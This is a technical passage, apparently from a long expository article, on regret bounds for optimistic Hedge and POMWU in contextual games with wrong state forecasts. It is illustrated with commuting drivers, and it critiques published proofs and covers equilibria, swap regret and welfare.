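In one game over 10,000 mornings, each of the two drivers with five routes had a bound of 56. With four equally common states, each state has 2,500 mornings, so each driver's bound is about 40 per state and 159 in total. Separate copies of plain Hedge gave a total bound of 359. The coin-toss argument does not rule out this improvement, because the costs within a state now change only when the other learners change their strategies.

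Keeping one learner for each state separates the states only if every driver does it. If one driver ignores the weather and runs a single learner, what she learned on icy mornings affects how she drives on clear ones, and so affects everybody's clear mornings. A driver who forecasts wrongly causes a similar disturbance, because she uses a strategy meant for a clear morning on an icy one. The other drivers' learners keep their Hedge-like guarantees, which hold whatever the opponents do, but they lose the faster rates.

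### Which guarantees carry over

Every improvement in regret bounds for unchanging games carries over state by state. Chen and Peng (2020), in *Hedging in games*, proved that plain Hedge cannot beat the √T rate even when both players in a two-player game use it, so optimistic Hedge's gain comes from its guess. They also lowered optimistic Hedge's regret in two-player games to order T^(1/6). Daskalakis, Fishelson and Golowich (2021), in *Near-Optimal No-Regret Learning in General Games*, lowered this to a power of log T for any number of players, and *A Logarithmic Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (2026) reduced it to log T. Ha (2026), in *A Horizon-Independent Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, proved that with a suitable fixed learning rate the regret stays below a constant however many rounds are played, though the proof does not give the constant's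 size.

With two players, optimistic Hedge keeps each player's regret to order K ln K at every horizon T. With three players, Dagan and colleagues show that for any fixed learning rate up to some small constant, there are games in which one player's regret grows exponentially in K. Unless the learning rate is exponentially small, the regret in such a game also grows in proportion to T.

In this construction, two players' strategies settle into a cycle that repeats every four rounds, and the third player's payoff depends on that cycle. With a period of q = 4, the expression 1/2 − cos(2π/q) is positive, so the third player loses a little in every cycle. Slow learners cannot normally oscillate that fast, so the construction divides the two players' actions into groups of eight, and each group drives the next to oscillate twice as fast. POMWU uses a fixed learning rate, so it has this weakness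 in every state.

Ha and Luo (2026) fix this in *Cautiously Adaptive Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* by letting the learning rate vary. Their algorithm slows a player's learning when she is doing much better or much worse than a smoothed version of the usual benchmark. Slowing down, even when she is winning, keeps her losses and everyone else's predictable. Each player's regret is then at most 5120 √J ln K at every horizon, and it stays of order √(T ln K) if the others do not cooperate. The bound in *Constant Individual Regret in General Games* is also independent of T, but it grows like the 21st power of the number of players.

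The table shows what these results become with m states and perfect forecasts, leaving out constant factors.

| Source | Rule in each copy | One player's regret in an unchanging game | Contextual regret with m states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sessa and colleagues | Hedge, any opponents | √(T ln K) | √(m T ln K) |
| Syrgkanis and colleagues | optimistic Hedge | √J ln K · T^(1/4) | √J ln K · m^(3/4) T^(1/4) |
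| Chen and Peng | optimistic Hedge, two players | (ln K)^(5/6) T^(1/6) | (m ln K)^(5/6) T^(1/6) |
| *A Logarithmic Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* | optimistic Hedge | √J ln K · log T | m √J ln K · log T |
| Ha and Luo | optimistic Hedge, adaptive rate | √J ln K | m √J ln K |

As the regret guarantee for a single game improves, the factor by which splitting increases the regret bound approaches m. This factor does not grow with T, so over a long enough game the extra learners add almost no regret per round.

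"Long enough" can be very long, though. For two drivers with five routes, Ha and Luo's bound is about 11,650 per state, more than the total loss possible over the 10,000 mornings. It drops below plain Hedge's bound only after about 42 million rounds in the same state. Over a commuter's working life, the T^(1/4) result from 2015 still gives a smaller bound.

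## How much can wrong forecasts cost a single player?

POMWU keeps one copy of optimistic Hedge per state and acts through the forecast state's copy. A driver who forecasts the wrong state therefore acts through the wrong copy for one morning. Since costs lie between −1 and 1, that morning costs her at most 2 more than it would have with the right forecast. If a wrong forecast doesn't raise her costs on later mornings, 100 wrong forecasts cost her at most 200 more in total. The bounds that Capitaine and colleagues published for POMWU allow for far more than that, but a short argument shows that allowing 2 per mistake is enough.

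In what follows, one player runs POMWU with full-information feedback. The other players may do anything at all, including trying to hurt her.

### The published bounds

Each time a state occurs, compare that round with the previous round in the same state. Square the largest change in any action's cost, and add these squares up over all rounds to get D. Do the same with the distance the player's strategy moved to get S. (The first visit to a state counts as a change from stored costs of zero and an even split.) Proposition 5 of Capitaine and colleagues is the inequality

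contextual regret ≤ [(5 + ln K) L + m ln K] / η + η (D + 4L) − S / (16η).

With L = 0, this is the previous section's bound for optimistic Hedge summed over m copies, with a smaller constant in the last term. Each mistake adds (5 + ln K)/η + 4η to the bound. The last term is negative, so the bound still holds without it. That term is useful only when the other players are learning too.

Against arbitrary opponents, an action's cost can jump from −1 to 1 between two visits to a state, so D can be as large as 4T. Proposition 8 uses this worst case. With η of order √(ln K (L + m) / (L + T)), it gives a contextual regret of order

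√(ln K (L + m)(L + T)).

Without mistakes, this is √(m T ln K), the same rate as for players who see the state before they act. With mistakes, the average regret per round still goes to zero as long as L grows more slowly than T.

Suppose there are 10,000 mornings, five routes, five states and 100 wrong forecasts. With D = 4T and the best possible η, which is about 0.129, Proposition 5 bounds the driver's regret at about 10,400. The largest possible regret is 20,000, reached when the driver's loss is 1 every morning and the benchmark's is −1, so the bound rules out only about the upper half of the range. The wrong forecasts directly account for about half of the bound, adding about 52 each. Nearly all the rest is the term ηD, which is this large because the wrong forecasts raise the best η.

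The driver cannot lose 52 on a single morning. A charge that large makes sense only if a wrong forecast damages what she has learned and so adds to her losses on later mornings. The wrong forecast on morning 3 of the previous section's five-morning example did no such damage, because both copies ended up with exactly the weights they would have had without it.

### A twin who always knows the state

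That observation leads to a better bound. Suppose the driver has a twin who runs POMWU with the same learning rate but always knows the true state before leaving. The twin faces the same sequence of states and the same costs that the driver observed.

1. At the start, the twin's copies are identical to the driver's.
2. After each round, POMWU updates the copy for the true state, using the costs that each action had. The forecast plays no part in the update. If the driver's and the twin's copies were identical before the round, they are therefore identical after it.
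3. In a round where the driver's forecast is right, both act through the same copy and use the same mixed strategy, so they have the same expected cost.
4. In a round where her forecast is wrong, they may use different strategies. Both costs lie between −1 and 1, so hers is at most 2 higher.
5. The benchmark depends only on the states and the costs, so it is the same for both.

Adding up the rounds gives

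driver's contextual regret ≤ twin's contextual regret + 2L.

The twin has perfect forecasts, so her regret is the sum of the regrets of m separate copies of optimistic Hedge. Syrgkanis and colleagues proved their bound for optimistic Hedge on any sequence of payoffs, and it applies to each copy. The result is

driver's contextual regret ≤ m ln K / η + η D + 2L.

In the five-morning example, the twin's expected costs match the driver's except on morning 3, when the twin pays 1/5 and the driver 4/5. (Costs in that example ran from 0 to 1, so the difference could not have been more than 1.)

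The argument still holds if opponents would have reacted differently to the twin, because she is only a calculation on the driver's records. The bound for optimistic Hedge holds for every sequence of forecasts and every sequence of costs, including costs that a hostile opponent chose after watching the driver. If the forecaster randomizes, the inequality holds for every outcome of the randomization, so it also holds on average, with the expected number of mistakes in place of L.

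The argument also works for any learning rule other than optimistic Hedge, as long as each copy learns only from the true states and the observed costs. With plain Hedge in each copy, the driver's regret is at most 2√(2 m T ln K) + 2L.

### What the difference amounts to

With D = 4T, the best learning rate for the twin is √(m ln K / 4T), and the driver's bound becomes 4√(m T ln K) + 2L. In the example, this bound is about 1,335 (about 1,135 from the twin and 200 from the mistakes), compared with 10,400 from Proposition 5. Both bounds use the same worst case for D. The table compares them for other numbers of mistakes, again with 10,000 mornings, five routes and five states.

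| Wrong forecasts | Learning rate that suits Proposition 5 best | Bound from Proposition 5 | Bound from the twin argument, with η = 0.014 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.014 | 1,135 | 1,135 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 3,446 | 1,155 |
| 100 | 0.129 | 10,397 | 1,335 |
| 1,000 | 0.388 | 34,127 | 3,135 |

Proposition 5 passes 20,000, the largest regret possible, at about 364 mistakes, or 3.6% of mornings. The twin's bound gets there only when about 94% of the forecasts are wrong. (Plain Hedge in each copy does slightly better than either in this worst case, with about 1,002 at 100 mistakes.)

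The gap between the two bounds widens as the game gets longer. Suppose the number of mistakes grows like √T, with 100 in 10,000 rounds and 1,000 in a million. Proposition 8 then gives regret of order T^(3/4), while the twin argument gives order √T. Between those two game lengths, Proposition 8's bound per round falls from 1.04 to 0.33, and the twin argument's falls from 0.133 to 0.013. By the twin argument, then, mistakes this rare don't slow the rate of learning.

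When costs within a state barely change, the regret bound depends mainly on the number of wrong forecasts, L. In the alternating game, where a works crew blocks the two roads on alternate days, D is only 2. Costs run from 0 to 1, so each wrong forecast adds at most 1 to the bound. With a learning rate of 0.83, the driver's regret is at most 3.3 + L for any number of days. After ten wrong forecasts, her regret is at most 13.3, while Proposition 5 gives a bound of 99.

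### Can a better algorithm pay less than 2 per mistake?

A player's regret can grow in proportion to the number of wrong forecasts, whatever algorithm she uses. Suppose a driver chooses between two roads each morning, and there are two possible states. The right road for the state costs −1 and the other costs 1. On most mornings the covariates reveal the state, but on 2L of them they carry no information and a fair coin decides the state. Any forecaster makes L mistakes on average over those 2L mornings. Any strategy has an expected cost of 0 on each of them, while the benchmark's cost is −1, so the driver's expected regret is at least 2L.

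The √(m T ln K) part of the bound is also necessary, up to a constant factor. The previous section showed that even a player who always knows the state has regret of this order when coin tosses set the costs. So √(m T ln K) + L is the best possible order for a guarantee against arbitrary opponents. A wrong forecast can still cost less than 2. For example, the driver loses nothing if both copies recommend the same road.

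### The learning rate

The two bounds lead to different choices of η. In Proposition 5, every mistake adds a term that shrinks as η grows, so a player who expects more mistakes should choose a larger η. Before the game starts, she also has to know roughly how many mistakes she will make, which is possible if her forecaster has a guarantee on how many it makes.

The mistakes add 2L to the twin's bound whatever η is, so the player can choose the rate that would be best if all her forecasts were right, without knowing L. If she instead follows the published advice and uses η = 0.129 in the example, the twin's bound rises from 1,335 to about 5,410. The faster rate makes her copies overreact to individual mornings and has no benefit, because the mistakes do no lasting damage.

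She still needs to know T or, better, D, but Syrgkanis and colleagues give a way around this. The player starts with a guess at how much the costs will vary. Whenever the squared changes to date add up to more than the guess, she doubles it, lowers the learning rate and restarts the algorithm. Against any opponent, her regret is then at most of order log T · √D, plus a smaller term. She can do this separately in each copy. The restarts depend only on the costs she has observed in that state, so the twin restarts at the same moments and the earlier argument still holds. The method worsens the bound by a factor of log T, which is about 9 at 10,000 rounds.

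### Why the published proof charges more

The proof of Proposition 5 analyses the mirror-descent version of POMWU from the previous section, listed as Algorithm 5 in the appendix, rather than the version defined in the main text. In the mirror-descent version, a wrong forecast erases whatever the true state's copy had learned and replaces it with weights based on the forecast state's copy.

To argue that the two versions are equivalent, Capitaine and colleagues go through the earlier rounds in a given state one at a time. They assume that each update started from the weights the previous one left in that state's copy. But if the forecast in one of those rounds was wrong, the update started from another copy's weights.

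The next step of the proof uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(p, q) = Σ_a p(a) ln( p(a) / q(a) ).

Here p is the benchmark's strategy in some state and q is the strategy given by the player's current weights. The proof tracks this divergence because it measures how much the copy still has to learn. At the start q is uniform, so the divergence is at most ln K, which gives the starting-up cost of ln K / η. After a wrong forecast, the copy holds weights from another state, and the proof again bounds the damage by ln K, on the grounds that the divergence between any two distributions is at most ln K.

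That is false in general. If p puts all its probability on one of two actions and q gives that action probability 0.01, the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6, which is well above ln 2, or about 0.69. The divergence grows without limit as the probability q gives that action goes to zero.

In one example, the driver uses η = 1. Taking the pass gives a loss of 0 when it is clear and 1 when it is icy, and taking the valley gives the reverse. She correctly forecasts 100 clear mornings, then 100 icy ones. The next morning is also icy, but she forecasts a clear pass. She then correctly forecasts 100 more icy mornings.

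- Under POMWU, her total cost is about 2.4. The two copies cost her about 0.7 each while they learn, and the wrong forecast costs her 1.
- Under Algorithm 5, the wrong forecast replaces the ice copy's weights with those of the clear copy, which has 100 mornings of evidence against the valley. She then drives over the icy pass for most of the next 100 mornings, until the new evidence outweighs the old. Her total cost is about 101.

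The benchmark's total is 0, so these totals are also her contextual regret. Proposition 5 bounds that regret by about 13 here, so it is false for Algorithm 5. The KL divergence accounts for the failure almost exactly. Right after the wrong forecast, the ice copy gives the valley a probability of about e^(−99), so the divergence from the benchmark is about 99. The proof bounds this divergence by ln 2.

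A smaller error in the proof also makes the published penalty per mistake too large. Each mistake adds 5/η to the base term ln K / η, and 4/η of that comes from the driver acting on the wrong copy's guess of the next cost. The proof divides this part by η, but under the lemma it uses, only the other terms should be divided by η. This part should therefore be 4, which is much less than 4/η at the usual small learning rates.

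Xia and colleagues, whose method for poker-playing language models follows the same scheme, add 2/η to their bound for each mistake. In their proof sketch, they note that a round with a wrong forecast costs at most 2, then raise this to 2/η on the grounds that a mistake interrupts the usual argument for optimistic learners. They also apply each copy's guarantee only to the rounds with correct forecasts. But a copy learns from all the rounds in its state, and its guarantee covers their total, so a good result in some rounds can offset a bad one in others. The twin argument avoids this problem by applying the guarantee to the twin's complete sequence of rounds. In the example with 100 mistakes, the bound of Xia and colleagues is about 4,080 if costs change as much as they can.

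### Proposition 5 still holds for POMWU

Despite the errors in the proof, the published result still holds for the algorithm that players would actually run. Proposition 5 without its last term follows from the twin's bound, because (5 + ln K)/η + 4η is more than 2 for every η. So Proposition 8 holds too.

The last term, −S/(16η), takes one more step. It concerns how much the driver's own strategy moves, and a wrong forecast can make it move a lot, since she switches to another copy's strategy for one round and then back again. Let S' be the same sum for the twin. The bound of Syrgkanis and colleagues contains a negative term at least as large as S'/(16η), so

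twin's contextual regret ≤ m ln K / η + η D − S' / (16η).

The driver's strategy differs from the twin's only in the L mispredicted rounds. Each of these affects at most two of the distances in S, the one to the previous visit to that state and the one to the next. Two mixed strategies are at most 2 apart, so each squared distance is at most 4, and S is at most S' + 8L. Putting this into the twin's bound and adding 2L gives

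driver's contextual regret ≤ m ln K / η + η D + (2 + 1/(2η)) L − S / (16η).

This bound has the same form as Proposition 5, but its penalty per mistake is smaller for every learning rate. At η = 0.129 the penalty is about 6, compared with about 52 in the published result. The penalty again depends on 1/η, but only because the bound keeps its last term. A player who faces arbitrary opponents doesn't need that term, and dropping it also removes the extra penalty.

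## What do wrong forecasts do when all the players are learning?

A player's regret bound contains a negative term whose size grows the more she changes her strategy. When all the players are learning, this term can offset the regret that her changes cause the other players, whose losses depend on what she does. Learning players can therefore keep their regrets far below the worst case, but each is also affected by the others' wrong forecasts. For example, a driver who misjudges the ice on a road changes the traffic for everyone else.

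### Why the sum of regrets stays bounded

Syrgkanis and colleagues say that an algorithm has "regret bounded by variation in utilities" if, on every sequence of costs,

regret ≤ α + β Σ_t d_t² − γ Σ_t s_t².

As before, d_t and s_t measure how far the player's costs and strategy have moved since the previous round. Optimistic Hedge has α = ln K / η, β = η and γ = 1/(4η). When all J players have the property, their movements cancel as follows.

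1. A player's expected cost for an action is an average over what the others do. With costs between −1 and 1, this average changes by at most the distance that the others' joint play moves. That distance is at most the sum of the distances that the J − 1 individual strategies move.
2. The square of a sum of J − 1 numbers is at most J − 1 times the sum of their squares. So d_t² is at most J − 1 times the sum of the others' s_t².
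3. Now add up the bounds of all the players. Each player's s_t² appears in the bounds of J − 1 others, so the d_t² add up to at most (J − 1)² times the sum of all the s_t².
4. If β (J − 1)² ≤ γ, the credits cover the charges in every round, and the sum of the regrets is at most J α.

For optimistic Hedge, the condition is η ≤ 1/(2(J − 1)). The players can run different algorithms, as long as each algorithm has the property with suitable constants.

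One player's regret can be large even when the sum of the regrets is bounded. With a learning rate of at most 1/4, the bound on the sum holds even in the three-player games of Dagan and colleagues, where one player's regret grows in proportion to T. The other two players must then together beat their best fixed actions by a margin that also grows in proportion to T. Both the sum and the largest regret need bounds, because social welfare depends on the sum and distance from equilibrium depends on the largest.

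With several states, d and s are measured between consecutive visits to the same state. If all forecasts are right, the four steps work in each state separately, and the sum of the contextual regrets is at most about m times as large as in a single game.

### A mistake reaches the other drivers

Suppose that on icy mornings a driver's loss is 0.1 in the valley and 0.6 on the pass, plus 0.4 if the other driver takes the same road. The other driver has learned to take the valley when it is icy, so her losses are 0.5 for the valley and 0.6 for the pass. One icy morning he wrongly forecasts a clear road and takes the pass, which changes her losses to 0.1 and 1.0. On the next icy morning he takes the valley again, and her losses return to 0.5 and 0.6.

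His single mistake makes two of her guesses wrong. On the day of the mistake, her ice copy predicts the usual costs, and on the next icy morning it predicts the unusual ones again. Each time her costs differ from the guess by 0.4, which adds 0.32 to her sum of squared changes.

Her own wrong forecasts don't change her copies' weights, but his do, because her ice copy records that morning's costs, which his mistake affected. The record is accurate because those costs occurred, and her benchmark counts them too.

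### Adding up the regrets

The twin argument from the previous section also works when all the players are learning, if each player has a twin who faces the traffic that actually occurred, including the effects of everyone's mistakes. L_tot is the total number of mispredictions by all players, and we assume every player uses η = 1/(4(J − 1)).

1. Each player's regret is at most the twin's regret plus 2 per mistake. Over all players this adds 2 L_tot.
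2. Take two consecutive visits to a state and one player. If none of the others made a mistake on either visit, they all played their twins' strategies, and the twins' credits cover the change in that player's costs.
3. A mistake by one player disturbs at most two cost changes for each of the J − 1 others. No cost can change by more than 2, so each disturbed change adds at most 4η to a bound. One mistake therefore adds at most 2(J − 1) · 4η = 2.
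4. On the first visit to a state, the copies expect costs of zero. The resulting errors add at most m/2 in total.

Together,

sum of contextual regrets ≤ 4 m J (J − 1) ln K + 4 L_tot + m/2.

The charge per mistake does not grow with the number of players. More drivers feel the disturbance, but the learning rate that keeps them stable is smaller by the same factor. Proposition 7 of Capitaine and colleagues uses the same learning rate and gives

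4J [ (5 + ln K) L_tot + m J ln K ] + L_tot / (J − 1).

Each mistake there adds about 264 with ten drivers and five routes. The table shows both bounds divided by the number of players, for five routes, five states and 100 mistakes per player over 10,000 mornings. No player's regret can exceed 20,000 over that time.

| Players | Average regret, Proposition 7 | Average regret, twin argument | Plain Hedge in each copy, any opponents |
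| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 5,452 | 433 | 1,002 |
| 10 | 26,771 | 690 | 1,002 |
| 50 | 133,800 | 1,977 | 1,002 |

With 20 or more players, plain Hedge has the lowest bound, because the start-up term for optimistic learners grows with the square of J. Plain Hedge loses this advantage in longer games. Over a million mornings with the same number of mistakes, its bound rises to about 8,200, while the twin argument's bound stays the same.

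A smaller learning rate reduces the disturbance from each mistake. With η = c/(J − 1), where c is at most 1/2, each mistake adds 2 + 8c and the start-up term becomes m J (J − 1) ln K / c. Players who expect many mistakes can therefore bring the amount added per mistake close to 2 by choosing a small c, and no algorithm can go below 2.

### One player's regret

For a single player the credits are of no help, so the bound has to rest on how slowly everybody moves. Between two visits to a state, a twin's strategy moves by at most 3η. For player j this gives

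regret ≤ m ln K / η + 9 (J − 1)² η³ T + 8η (mistakes of the others) + 2 (own mistakes) + η m.

If two drivers make 100 mistakes each and the example is otherwise the same, the learning rate η that minimizes the first two terms is about 0.074, and those terms then sum to 145. For each driver, the other's mistakes add 59 and her own add 200, so her bound is about 405. Another player's mistake adds at most 0.59 to her bound, while one of her own adds 2. The gap widens in longer games because the best η shrinks like T^(−1/4).

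Proposition 6 of Capitaine and colleagues is the published counterpart. Its order is

[ln K (L + m)]^(3/4) T^(1/4) √J,

where L is the largest number of mistakes any player makes. With its best learning rate, it gives about 4,175 in the example. The proof counts the jump that a player's strategy makes on a mispredicted visit and overlooks the jump back on the next one. The result survives, apart from the small term η m for first visits, because the rest of its penalty is so generous.

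### Why a shared forecaster helps

Proposition 6 also requires T to be at least of order J² L. With ten drivers and 100 mistakes, J² L is 10,000 mornings, and with 50 drivers it is 250,000. Capitaine and colleagues show in Proposition 9 that this condition is unnecessary if all players use the same forecasts.

If ten drivers use separate forecasters and each is wrong on 100 mornings, they may be wrong on different days, so the others' mistakes may make one driver's costs jump on up to 900 mornings. If the drivers share a forecaster, they are all wrong on the same 100 mornings. A driver's costs still cannot change by more than 2, even when everyone plays the wrong strategy at once. The term for the others' mistakes therefore falls from 8η(J − 1)L to 8ηL, or from 177 to 20 in this example, and each driver's bound falls from about 813 to 655.

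This improvement comes only from timing. A shared forecaster makes no fewer mistakes than a private one of the same quality, and a driver's own mistakes can still cost her 200.

### What equilibrium means when the state changes

When the state changes, the counterpart of a coarse correlated equilibrium is a rule ν that assigns a distribution over joint actions to every state. Capitaine and colleagues take the definition from the work on contextual games by Sessa and co-authors. The rule ν is a contextual coarse correlated equilibrium with error ε if, for every player j and every rule π from states to that player's own strategies,

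(1/T) Σ_t cost_j(ν(Z_t), Z_t) ≤ (1/T) Σ_t cost_j(π(Z_t), ν_−j(Z_t), Z_t) + ε.

Here ν_−j is what ν prescribes for the players other than j. No player can save more than ε per round by committing in advance to a rule of its own.

As in a fixed game, play with low regret approximates this equilibrium, but here ν(z) is the play in a round chosen at random from those in which state z occurred. The error ε is the largest contextual regret of any player, divided by T. For the two drivers above, ε is about 0.04.

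Wrong forecasts need no separate treatment here, because ν already includes the actions they lead to. If a driver misjudges one icy morning in a hundred, ν(ice) puts probability 1/100 on her driving over the pass. The alternative rule π can depend on the true state, so the definition covers even deviations that only someone who knew the state could carry out.

The condition in this definition can hold even when a player would gain by committing in one of the states. Suppose half the mornings are icy. A driver could save 0.2 on each icy morning by committing to the valley, but she would lose 0.3 by making any commitment on a clear morning, because she could no longer coordinate with the others. A rule π has to commit her in both states, so she would lose 0.05 on average and the condition holds.

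A contextual correlated equilibrium closes this gap. Its deviations are swap rules, which look at the state and the recommended action and may replace that action by another:

(1/T) Σ_t E[cost_j(a, Z_t)] ≤ (1/T) Σ_t E[cost_j(ρ(a_j, Z_t), a_−j, Z_t)] + ε,

where the joint action a comes from ν(Z_t) and ρ is any swap rule. The driver can now switch to the valley on icy mornings and follow her recommendations on clear ones.

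### Swap regret

The matching measure is contextual swap regret, the difference between a player's total cost and its total cost under the best swap rule in hindsight. If every player's swap regret is small, average play is close to a contextual correlated equilibrium, and the approximation error ε is again the largest regret divided by T.

A player can turn an algorithm with low contextual regret into one with low swap regret by running a separate instance of it for each action. Capitaine and colleagues adapt this construction, which Blum and Mansour devised for fixed games.

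1. Forecast the state, and ask each instance k for a mixed strategy p_k for that state.
2. Find a mixed strategy w with w = Σ_k w(k) p_k, and play it. Such a w always exists, because it is the stationary distribution of a Markov chain that moves from action k according to p_k.
3. When the round is over, give instance k the true state and the costs multiplied by w(k).

Because of the equation in step 2, w(k) is both the probability that the player plays action k and the weight the player gives to instance k's advice. Instance k has low regret against every rule for replacing action k, so adding up the regrets of the K instances bounds the player's regret against every swap rule.

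Capitaine and colleagues conclude that swap regret is at most K times the original bound. With plain Hedge in every copy, a closer count gives a factor of only √K. Instance k sees costs shrunk by w(k), so the price of its overreactions shrinks too, and over the K instances these prices add up to no more than for a single learner. Nor do the mistakes multiply. A wrong forecast costs instance k at most 2w(k), and these amounts add up to 2. Against arbitrary opponents, then,

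contextual swap regret ≤ 2 √(2 K m T ln K) + 2L.

In the example with 100 mistakes, this is about 1,994, compared with a bound of 1,002 on ordinary contextual regret. Multiplying by K would give about 5,000.

The faster rates are harder to extend to the construction. Corollary 2 of Capitaine and colleagues combines the construction with Proposition 6 and states an error that grows like K^(3/4), although the full factor of K would carry over. A larger problem is that Proposition 6 assumes all players run POMWU itself and therefore change their strategies slowly. A player who uses the construction plays a stationary distribution, which can shift a lot when the K strategies used to compute it shift a little. Fast rates for swap regret therefore need a separate proof that this distribution is stable.

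### Social welfare

Small regret does not make the players' total cost small, because everybody can be playing sensibly in a game that punishes selfish play. In many games, however, there is a limit to how bad this can get. The usual condition is Roughgarden's smoothness. In its version with states, there are constants δ > 0 and μ, with μ between 0 and 1, such that for any joint actions a and a* and any state z,

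Σ_j cost_j(a*_j, a_−j, z) ≤ δ · (total cost of a* in z) + μ · (total cost of a in z).

The left side is what the players would pay if each switched to its part of a* while the others stayed at a.

For example, suppose the travel time on a congested road is proportional to the number of drivers on it, with a constant that depends on the road and the state. Let x be the number of drivers who use the road now and y the number who would use it under a*. A driver who switches to the road alone shares it with at most x others, so the y drivers' travel times, if each switched alone, would sum to at most y(x + 1) times the constant. For whole numbers, y(x + 1) is at most (5/3)y² + (1/3)x². The total travel time on the road is x² times the constant now and y² times the constant under a*, so the condition holds with δ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3 in every state.

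Now let a* be the best joint action for each state, as a planner who knew the state would choose it, and let C* be its average total cost per round. The players' regrets limit how much more they paid than if each had switched to its part of a*. Smoothness limits what those switches would have cost. Putting the two together and solving for the players' own cost gives

average total cost ≤ δ/(1 − μ) · C* + (sum of contextual regrets) / ((1 − μ) T).

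The factor δ/(1 − μ) is an upper bound on the price of anarchy, the ratio between the cost of selfish play and the lowest possible cost, and equals 2.5 in the congestion example. For ten drivers who each make 100 mistakes, the last term is about 1.03 per morning, or 0.10 per driver, where each driver's cost is at most 1. Using Proposition 7 instead would make the last term about 40, four times the most that ten drivers can lose.

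*Learning in Games* (2016) reaches smoothness guarantees by a route that asks less of the learners. Each learner only has to do nearly as well as a slightly inflated version of its benchmark. Plain Hedge manages this against any costs between 0 and 1, since its total cost times (1 − η/2) is at most the benchmark's cost plus ln K / η. No player's mistake can disturb another's guarantee in this case, because the guarantee never relied on the others moving slowly. With one Hedge copy per state, the average total cost is at most

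[ δ C* + (J m ln K / η + L_tot) / T ] / (1 − μ − η/2).

The start-up term now grows with J instead of J², but the factor on C* is larger. For the ten drivers and η = 0.1, the bound for plain Hedge is 2.70 C* + 0.29, compared with 2.5 C* + 1.03 for optimistic learners. Plain Hedge therefore has the better guarantee when C* is below about 3.7.

### The T^(1/4) rate is out of date

Constant bounds have overtaken the T^(1/4) result of 2015, against which Capitaine and colleagues measured POMWU. The smallest explicit constant comes from *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games*, where every player's regret is at most

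96 √J (2 + ln K)

at every horizon, for costs between 0 and 1. For two drivers with five routes this is 490. It drops below plain Hedge's bound after about 75,000 rounds, far sooner than the bound of Ha and Luo, which is of the same order. The T^(1/4) bound stays the lowest for the first 58 million rounds.

Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026), in *Constant Regret in General Games via Higher-Order Optimism*, prove a constant bound by a different method, which they call HOOD. If every player uses it with the step size they recommend, then at every horizon each player's regret is at most

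45 (J + 1)³ [16 + 4 ln K + (ln K)²],

for payoffs between −1 and 1. Two drivers with five routes get about 30,400, which says nothing until they have played 15,200 rounds. Ten drivers get about 1.5 million.

Optimistic Hedge uses the last cost as its forecast. HOOD extrapolates from the last J + 1 rounds, as if continuing a curve through J + 1 points, and blends in its own earlier guesses to keep the extrapolation from swinging wildly. The number J + 1 comes from the proof. A player's costs change because another player moved, and that player moved because its own costs changed, which forms a chain going back through earlier rounds. Abbadi and colleagues show that they can control any chain in which a player appears twice. Any other chain has a new player at each step, so it ends after at most J players.

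### Do constant bounds survive mistakes?

With perfect forecasts, running one copy of HOOD per state gives m times the constant. However, the theorem assumes that every player follows the algorithm in every round, and a wrong forecast breaks that assumption. By the twin argument, a player's own mistakes add only the usual 2 each, but the twin's bound also requires the other players to follow the algorithm, and they make mistakes too.

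The direct damage looks small. If another player's mistake makes a single cost jump by x for one round, optimistic Hedge makes two wrong guesses, with squared errors totaling 2x². The jump affects HOOD's guesses for longer. Without the blending, two players' algorithms would make errors of x, 3x, 3x and x, whose squares total 20x². Abbadi and colleagues' estimate for the blended version implies a total of at most 4x². Their proof does not cover the reaction that follows, when the disturbed player moves and so disturbs the others. A bound that grows in proportion to the number of mistakes seems plausible, but it does not follow from the theorem.

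Abbadi and colleagues protect against opponents who ignore the algorithm by having a player switch permanently to a standard method once its regret exceeds the constant. Wrong forecasts could trigger this switch needlessly, leaving the player with only a √T regret guarantee. This is unlikely while the constant is so large, since for two drivers it would take about 15,000 mistakes that each add 2 to regret, but it becomes a real risk as the constants shrink.

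Players with a shared forecaster have a simple way to keep a bound that doesn't depend on T. They all know when the forecast was wrong, so they can all reset the copy for that day's state and start it afresh. The mistakes then cut the game into at most m + L stretches of correct forecasts, where L is the forecaster's number of mistakes. In each stretch the constant bound B applies from the beginning. Each player's contextual regret is at most

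(m + L) B + 2L.

The bound is large. With payoffs scaled from −1 to 1, the smallest B for two drivers with five routes is about 980, so five states and 100 mistakes give a bound of roughly 103,000. Plain Hedge's bound is smaller for the first 160 million rounds.

For players who cannot tell when the others have erred, Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2024), in *Corrupted Learning Dynamics in Games*, come closest to an answer. They study players who sometimes depart from the strategy their algorithm recommends, and they add up the distances between the recommended and the actual strategies. Let C_j be player j's total and C the total for everyone. Their algorithm keeps player j's swap regret, up to constant factors, below

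J K^(5/2) log T + √( C (J K² + K^(5/2)) log T ) + C_j,

and nobody needs to know C in advance. A wrong forecast fits this model well. Seen from the ice copy, a driver who acts through her clear copy on an icy morning has departed from the recommendation by a distance of at most 2, and the costs she then observes are still correct. With one copy of the algorithm per state, C_j is therefore at most 2L for a player with L mistakes.

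A player's own mistakes count in full in this bound, while the other players' mistakes count only under the square root. If the players' mistakes stay below a fixed total as T grows, swap regret still grows no faster than log T. Tsuchiya and colleagues point out that this asymmetry gives each player a reason to stay with the algorithm, since departing from it hurts that player far more than it hurts the others.

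## How few mistakes can a forecaster make when some rule is always right?

The regret bounds so far take L, the number of wrong forecasts, as given. The smallest L a player can achieve depends on what her covariates reveal about the state, and she has to assume some link between the two to guarantee anything better than guessing.

The strongest common assumption is realizability. The player draws up a set of rules, called her hypothesis class H, each of which assigns a state to every possible value of her covariates. She assumes that one of these rules is right every morning, though she doesn't know which. H might contain the rule "icy at 2 degrees or below, clear otherwise", along with the same rule for every other cutoff. Players with different covariates need different classes, so each has her own bound on mistakes. The assumption is fragile because a single faulty thermometer reading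 can leave no rule in H that fits the record, so the next section drops it.

### Counting mistakes in the worst case

In 1988 Nick Littlestone introduced the mistake-bound model. In each round, the forecaster sees the covariates, forecasts the state, and then learns the true state. Nature can choose any covariates and states, and may react to earlier forecasts, as long as some rule in H fits every round. Nature need not settle on that rule in advance, and the model involves no probabilities. The mistake bound is the largest number of wrong forecasts that nature can force, however long the game lasts.

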